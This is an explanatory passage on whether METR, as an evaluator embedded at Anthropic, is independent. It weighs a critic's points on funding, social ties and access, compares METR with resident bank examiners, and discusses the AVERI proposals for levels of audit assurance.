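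METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. But AI companies have given it tokens, meaning free use of their models, which METR says it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges objects that tokens are these companies' main product and that METR's could be worth millions of dollars. Using a company's tokens to examine that company seems harmless, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR mostly used Anthropic's for data analysis during the November assessment. Free tokens for METR's general research and engineering are more like a subsidy. METR could presumably pay for those itself, which would also fit better with Anthropic's own criterion that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally.

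Gyges also traces the original sources of METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Coefficient's main donors have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. According to Gyges, METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient had paid for. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but acknowledges having no proof. These connections mean that some of METR's money comes indirectly from people who would lose money if a harsh report hurt Anthropic, though they don't show that anyone at Anthropic can influence METR's grants.

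METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a shared research center, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Its founder was a colleague of Anthropic's founders at OpenAI. Gyges compares this with accounting, where auditors generally can't audit a company run by people they have lived with or dated. METR's statement is too general to show whether the six people at Anthropic would fail such a test. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This is a good idea because it would cost METR little and could answer the part of the criticism that outsiders are least able to check.

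METR's strongest point is its power to publish. Anthropic can't veto its findings, and METR has publicly criticized two of the company's risk reports. But redactions and METR's own caution limit what it publishes. METR admitted in the Frontier Risk Report that it held back some unflattering claims.

METR has no legal right to remain at Anthropic. Gyges thinks METR's staff must know that the company can remove them if they "don't play nice". Expelling METR after such a public pledge would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection. But Anthropic could gradually reduce METR's access or leave it out of a new project. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI, which shows that it can leave out an established tester without a public explanation.

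Gyges is also partly right about numbers. METR had about 35 employees in September, while Anthropic had thousands. Two and a half people were enough to find that a sentence in a risk report was misleading, because they knew where to look and could ask for the figures behind it. They could not have verified that the whole company was following its safety commitments, which was the job Amodei described. METR can hire more people with its new funding, but it will take time to build up staff who can do this work.

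The best reply to Gyges is that METR later told the public that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold and had redacted most of its best evidence. An evaluator that was only providing cover would be unlikely to do that. But METR agreed in both May and November that the risk in question was low, though it criticized the reasoning. It hasn't yet had to tell Anthropic that a profitable model is too dangerous to use, and nobody knows how either organization would behave if it did.

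Cotra argues more generally that if evaluators have to show their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which of them are competent and "hard-hitting", and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. This would make METR's social ties less important, since readers could check its reasoning. But readers can check only the evidence that the company lets the evaluator publish, so heavy redaction makes the ties matter more.

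METR has also made more modest claims about its role than others have. It warned that its pilot with the four companies "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Much of Gyges's criticism is directed at Amodei's description of the arrangement, particularly the comparison with banks.

### Resident bank examiners

Large banks sometimes have government examiners who work in their offices, read confidential records and talk to staff regularly. Amodei cited this as a precedent for embedding evaluators, and Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. The comparison describes quite well where the evaluators sit and what they see.

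METR has much less power than bank examiners, who work for a public agency that the bank can't dismiss. The law entitles examiners to see the bank's records, and their agency can order a bank to change its practices or punish it for refusing. METR has none of these powers. Gyges is right about this basic difference but overstates it by writing that examiners will send bank employees to prison, since that takes a prosecutor and a court.

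Bank supervision suggests that who pays for an audit matters less than whether they can stop paying. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gets most of its funding from fees on those banks. It can still be strict with them because they have to pay regardless of what it finds. An evaluator could be independent in the same way if AI companies had to pay it regardless of its findings, whereas one that takes no payment can still be vulnerable if the company controls its access.

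METR does better than bank examiners at informing the public, because it publishes its conclusions. Examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential, so the public normally learns of a problem only if the regulator takes formal action or the bank fails. METR has no power to act on its conclusions, so most of its influence comes from publishing them.

Gyges calls the comparison a "malicious lie" meant to sabotage real regulation. That goes too far, because Amodei wrote that embedding had a precedent in banking but did not claim that METR would have a regulator's powers. Still, a reader who knows only that banks have resident examiners would probably assume that METR has far more authority than it does, so "resident researcher" would be a more accurate name for the job.

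### AVERI and levels of assurance

No task force took up the 2020 report's questions about auditing on the scale the report proposed. In January 2026, Miles Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote and study auditing. AVERI is a single nonprofit rather than a joint effort by all interested parties, but it has taken up many of the questions the task force would have faced.

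That same month, in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed that auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would have deep and secure access to private information. Like METR's pilot, such an audit would cover the organization as well as its models.

The paper proposed four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest was a time-limited audit of a particular system, similar to the better outside testing that companies already allowed. The highest was continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive its auditors, and would be strong enough to support a treaty between countries. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues recommended the first level as a starting point for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

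These assurance levels describe how much confidence readers can place in the result. They differ from the access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed, which describe what a company lets evaluators see. A company that opened all its files to an auditor for only one afternoon would provide excellent access but poor assurance. METR's work at Anthropic probably goes beyond the lowest assurance level, since it included interviews and internal records over 11 weeks. It is far below the highest, because METR largely has to assume that Anthropic supplies its data honestly.

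Cotra doubts that the field is ready to audit anything. She argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. She therefore thinks outsiders should focus on investigating open questions and producing evidence, and that standards should come later.

METR's reviews lend some support to both views. Anthropic had set itself a definite threshold for the speed-up, so METR could compare the public claim with the private figures and show that the wording was misleading. This is auditing much as Brundage imagines it. But METR's estimate of the speed-up was very uncertain even with the private evidence, which suggests that the methods still need work. Auditors can already check companies' definite claims, although a company that expects an audit has more reason to avoid making them.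 Auditors will need more research before they can check other claims.

Better research won't settle who appoints the evaluators or who can remove them. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. METR already has funding that doesn't come directly from the companies, but it has no right to stay after giving a company unwelcome findings, and only a government could grant that right.
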